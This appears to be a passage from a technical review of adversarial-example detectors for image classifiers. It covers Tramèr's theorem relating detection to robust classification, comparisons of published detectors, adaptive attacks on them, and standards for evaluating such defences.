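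Results with mathematical guarantees fit the theorem closely. A certified classifier, one with a proof that no permitted perturbation changes its answer on a given image, reached 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. At twice those budgets, the classifier reached 33% at 8/255 and the detector 32% at 16/255.

### What published detectors imply

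A claim that a detector has 90% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255 implies, by the theorem, that a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at 4/255 exists. When Tramèr wrote, the best classifier trained without outside data reached about 79% at that budget.

He made the same comparison for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only separate error rates, he added the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's clean error to get an upper limit on the robust risk. One CIFAR-10 detector had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, so its robust accuracy with detection was at least 56% for ℓ2 attacks of up to 4.0. The best classifier he knew of reached 10% robust accuracy for attacks of up to 2.0. Adding the rates can count the same image twice, so the implied accuracy may be higher. This calculation doesn't work with an AUROC alone.

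The table lists six of the detectors. LID and the Mahalanobis distance appeared in the previous section, and the other four are by Miller, Hendrycks, Roth, Jha and their co-authors.

| Detector | Test | Implied accuracy, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| LID | MNIST, ℓ2 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis distance | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
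| Hendrycks, 2017 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| Roth, 2019 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha, 2019 | ImageNet, ℓ∞ 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier with higher robust accuracy than any that existed. The margin was mostly wide, though one detector implied only 7% where the best classifier had 5%. None of the papers mentioned this implication. Most had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treated their results as if they held against the worst-case attack. In a 2017 review, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detectors.

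Tramèr argues that the implied classifier is surprising even though nobody can run it, because no one has yet found a way to get robust classifiers from unlimited computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images. The shortfall is on new images, and several studies suggest that more training data would reduce it. The construction uses no data beyond what the detector needed. Tramèr acknowledges that this is an argument from experience, not a proof.

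#### The comparison today

Classifiers have improved since then. At ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the best model in Bunzel's 2026 review kept 75.3% accuracy under attack. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer on CIFAR-10 images mixed with images from a diffusion model. It reached 74.97% under attack, with a higher clean accuracy of 95.76%. At ℓ2 0.5, the best accuracy under attack in Bunzel's review is 87.28%.

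RobustBench does not rank CIFAR-10 models at 4/255, but the accuracy of Wu and colleagues' network at that budget should lie between 75%, its accuracy at 8/255, and 96%, its accuracy on clean images. A claim of 90% detection at 8/255 may therefore no longer imply a classifier with record accuracy. The same claim at 16/255 would imply a classifier about 15 percentage points better than any in the ranking.

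### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem concerns the worst permitted perturbation for each image, whether or not anyone could find it. It is therefore consistent with a detector catching 99% of ordinary PGD images, and it doesn't rule out detectors that work against attackers who can't see the detector or can't run a long search.

Yun and colleagues tested their detector against SimBA, an attack that needs only the classifier's outputs. With 1,000 queries per image at 8/255, SimBA reduced the undefended classifier's accuracy to 5.5%. With the detector set to a 5% false alarm rate, the attack failed on 97.6% of the images the classifier had originally classified correctly. SimBA made no attempt to evade the detector in this test, so the result supports the detector mainly against attackers who don't know about it.

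The theorem is also compatible with detectors of modest claimed robustness, as the rows for Roth and Jha show. Even a detector that only matched the best classifiers under the theorem would have a real advantage, because it would withstand perturbations twice as large as they do. In many uses, it is acceptable to have a person check an image instead of classifying it.

Limits on classifiers carry over to detectors too. For some artificial tasks, researchers have proved that high clean accuracy forces a high robust risk at ε. By the theorem, high clean accuracy then also forces a high robust risk with detection at 2ε. (Tramèr's paper has ε/2 at this point, but his theorem gives 2ε.)

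### Detectors under direct attack

In 2017, Metzen and colleagues ran one of the earliest tests with an attacker who knew about the detector, using their CIFAR-10 detector and an ℓ∞ budget of one grey level. The attacker tried to fool the classifier and the detector together, with varying weight on each aim. For some weights, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell close to chance while the classifier's accuracy dropped below 30%. They then trained a second detector on such attacks, recomputing them as the detector changed, as in adversarial training. Its accuracy stayed above 70% at every weight.

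Metzen and colleagues counted only attacked images that the classifier got wrong, which matters because an attacker can always evade a detector by leaving the image unchanged. If the test set was balanced, the detector's 70% accuracy means that its false positive and false negative rates add up to 60%. Since the classifier gets 8.7% of clean images wrong, the theorem then implies a classifier with at least 31% robust accuracy at half a grey level. This is plausible because the adversarially trained VGG-16 that Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured kept 72% accuracy under PGD at two grey levels. But Metzen and colleagues suggest that the perturbations that fool the hardened detector may just have become harder for gradient methods to find. If so, a better search could push the detector's accuracy below 70%.

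#### A detector that compares layers

Yun and colleagues scored their layer-comparing detector by the share of images on which an informed attack fails, counting only images that the classifier got right beforehand. An attack fails if the classifier still gives the correct class or the detector flags the image. They used a standard ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 and Orthogonal-PGD, an existing attack designed for testing detectors:

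| Detector | ℓ∞ 0.01, 5% false alarms | ℓ∞ 8/255, 5% false alarms | ℓ∞ 8/255, 50% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0% | 28.2% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0% | 1.6% |

A budget of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, so tripling the budget cut the attacker's failure rate by more than half. With fixed attacks, the detector's score for mismatches between layers had mostly improved as the budget grew.

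The last column makes all the detectors look better than they are, because its score ignores false alarms. Tramèr's definition of robust accuracy counts false alarms as errors, so a system that rejects half of all clean images can't score above 50%.

An attack aimed directly at the combined detector score was more effective. With a perturbation budget of 8/255 and a 5% false alarm rate, it failed on only 20.7% to 23.4% of images, depending on how much weight the attacker gave to evasion. At the same settings, the detector caught 99.3% of ordinary PGD attacks. Yun and colleagues tried three weights and say that stronger attacks remain to be tested, so the true failure rate may be lower.

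The mismatch between layers made the attack somewhat harder. On 1,000 successful PGD images, the median cosine between the direction that most increases the classifier's error and the direction that most reduces the rebuilding score was −0.76, and the cosine was negative for 99.8% of the images. A small step towards one goal therefore usually worked against the other, but the attack still found perturbations that achieved both on most images.

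Replacing the standard network with an adversarially trained one greatly improved the result, with the attack failing on 93.3% to 93.6% of images at a 5% false alarm rate. BEYOND improved just as much, from 19.5% to 93.2% at a 25% false alarm rate, so the choice of classifier mattered more than the choice of detector.

The theorem can be used to check the 93% figure. Suppose the adversarially trained network has a clean accuracy of 85%. Subtracting 15% for clean errors, 5% for false alarms and about 5.5% for successful attacks (6.5% of the remaining 85%) leaves a robust accuracy with detection of about 75% at 8/255. By the theorem, this implies a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 75% at 4/255. Such classifiers exist, so the result is believable.

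#### A second network that checks the first

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) copied a trained classifier and retrained the copy on attacks designed to fool both networks. Their detector rejects an image if the copy gives a low probability to the class the original predicts. They tested it on CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and STL-10 (larger photographs in ten classes).

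Against informed attacks at ℓ∞ 8/255, the detector's AUROC was between 0.79 and 0.81 on all three datasets, including for attacks not used in training. At a false alarm rate of about 5%, it accepted 57% of successful attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 51% on STL-10. Four simpler detectors, attacked in the same way, each had an AUROC of 0.03 or lower on CIFAR-10. A value so far below 0.5 means that the detector usually scored attacked images as more normal than clean ones. A simplified Mahalanobis detector accepted every attack.

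The results depended on the norm. With an ℓ2 budget of 3.0, the detector accepted about 95% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but 38% on STL-10. Image size may explain the difference. In a 32×32 image, the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 used in training allows an ℓ2 length of at most 1.74, so a perturbation of length 3.0 is larger than any in training. In a 96×96 image, the standard size for STL-10, the same ℓ∞ budget allows up to 5.2.

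Almost all of the detection performance came from retraining on informed attacks. Without it, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.82 to 0.01. During training, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also steered the attacks towards the late-layer activations typical of the target class. This steering improved the second network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but made detection worse, lowering the AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.83 to 0.79.

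By the same arithmetic, the CIFAR-10 system has a robust accuracy with detection of roughly one third at a budget of 8/255. The best adversarially trained classifiers reach 75% at that budget without rejecting any inputs. The detector's advantage is that it leaves the original classifier, with its 93% clean accuracy, unchanged.

### A vote among the layers

If an attack on a network's output leaves the earlier layers mostly intact, combining predictions from those layers might recover the correct class. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, built a classifier on this idea. They trained a linear probe for the image's class at every layer of a ResNet152, then attacked the network's final answer at ℓ∞ 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The probes' accuracy hardly changed except in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's class rose only there.

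They also attacked individual layers. An attack on an early layer mainly confused the early probes, and attacks on middle and late layers mainly confused the probes there. They concluded that an attack on one part of the network generally does not carry over to the others, and that the disagreement between layers could serve as a warning sign or a defence.

One defence gives the network several noisy copies of the image at different resolutions and combines the votes of many layers, using a rule that stops any one layer from dominating. Without adversarial training, it scored about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 against AutoAttack at 8/255. The best scores in the ranking at the time were 73.7% and 42.7%.

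In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defence with its published code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 62% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, close to the results in the code's documentation, but fell to 11% and 14% under attacks adapted to the defence. The random noise and the voting rule had caused *gradient masking*, in which the gradient no longer points towards the adversarial images that exist nearby.

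Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that some perturbations in the first version of this re-evaluation had mistakenly reached 160/255, twenty times the limit. The 11% and 14% come from the corrected version. Fort describes the remaining robustness as "non-trivial", which is fair for a network without adversarial training, but it is far below the original claim.

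The re-evaluation does not overturn the layer measurements, since Sun and colleagues also found that early and middle blocks keep much of the information about the original class. But those measurements describe attacks on the final output, and an attacker who knows that the defense counts every layer's vote can target every layer.

### Standards for testing a detector

AutoAttack is not a sufficient test of a detector or of an unusual classifier. Croce and colleagues use it for RobustBench but also invite outside tests with attacks adapted to each defence. Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked every detector in their comparison through its own score, so the baselines and the new method were tested against the same kind of attack. Tramèr asks authors to report the robust risk with detection, which combines clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks in one number and can be compared directly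 with the results of classifiers at half the perturbation budget.

An attack may fail only because it is weak. One check is to alter the classifier so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, and then see whether the attack finds it. The attack used in the original evaluation of the voting defence found it for only 60% of images. Another check is to run an attack that uses no gradients. If it succeeds where a gradient attack failed, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

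The attack needs checking as well. After their error, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues saved the finished images to disk and used a separate program to measure them and run the original defence on them. Vashagh and Razavi-Far confirmed that each attacked image they kept was within its budget and made the classifier predict the chosen class.
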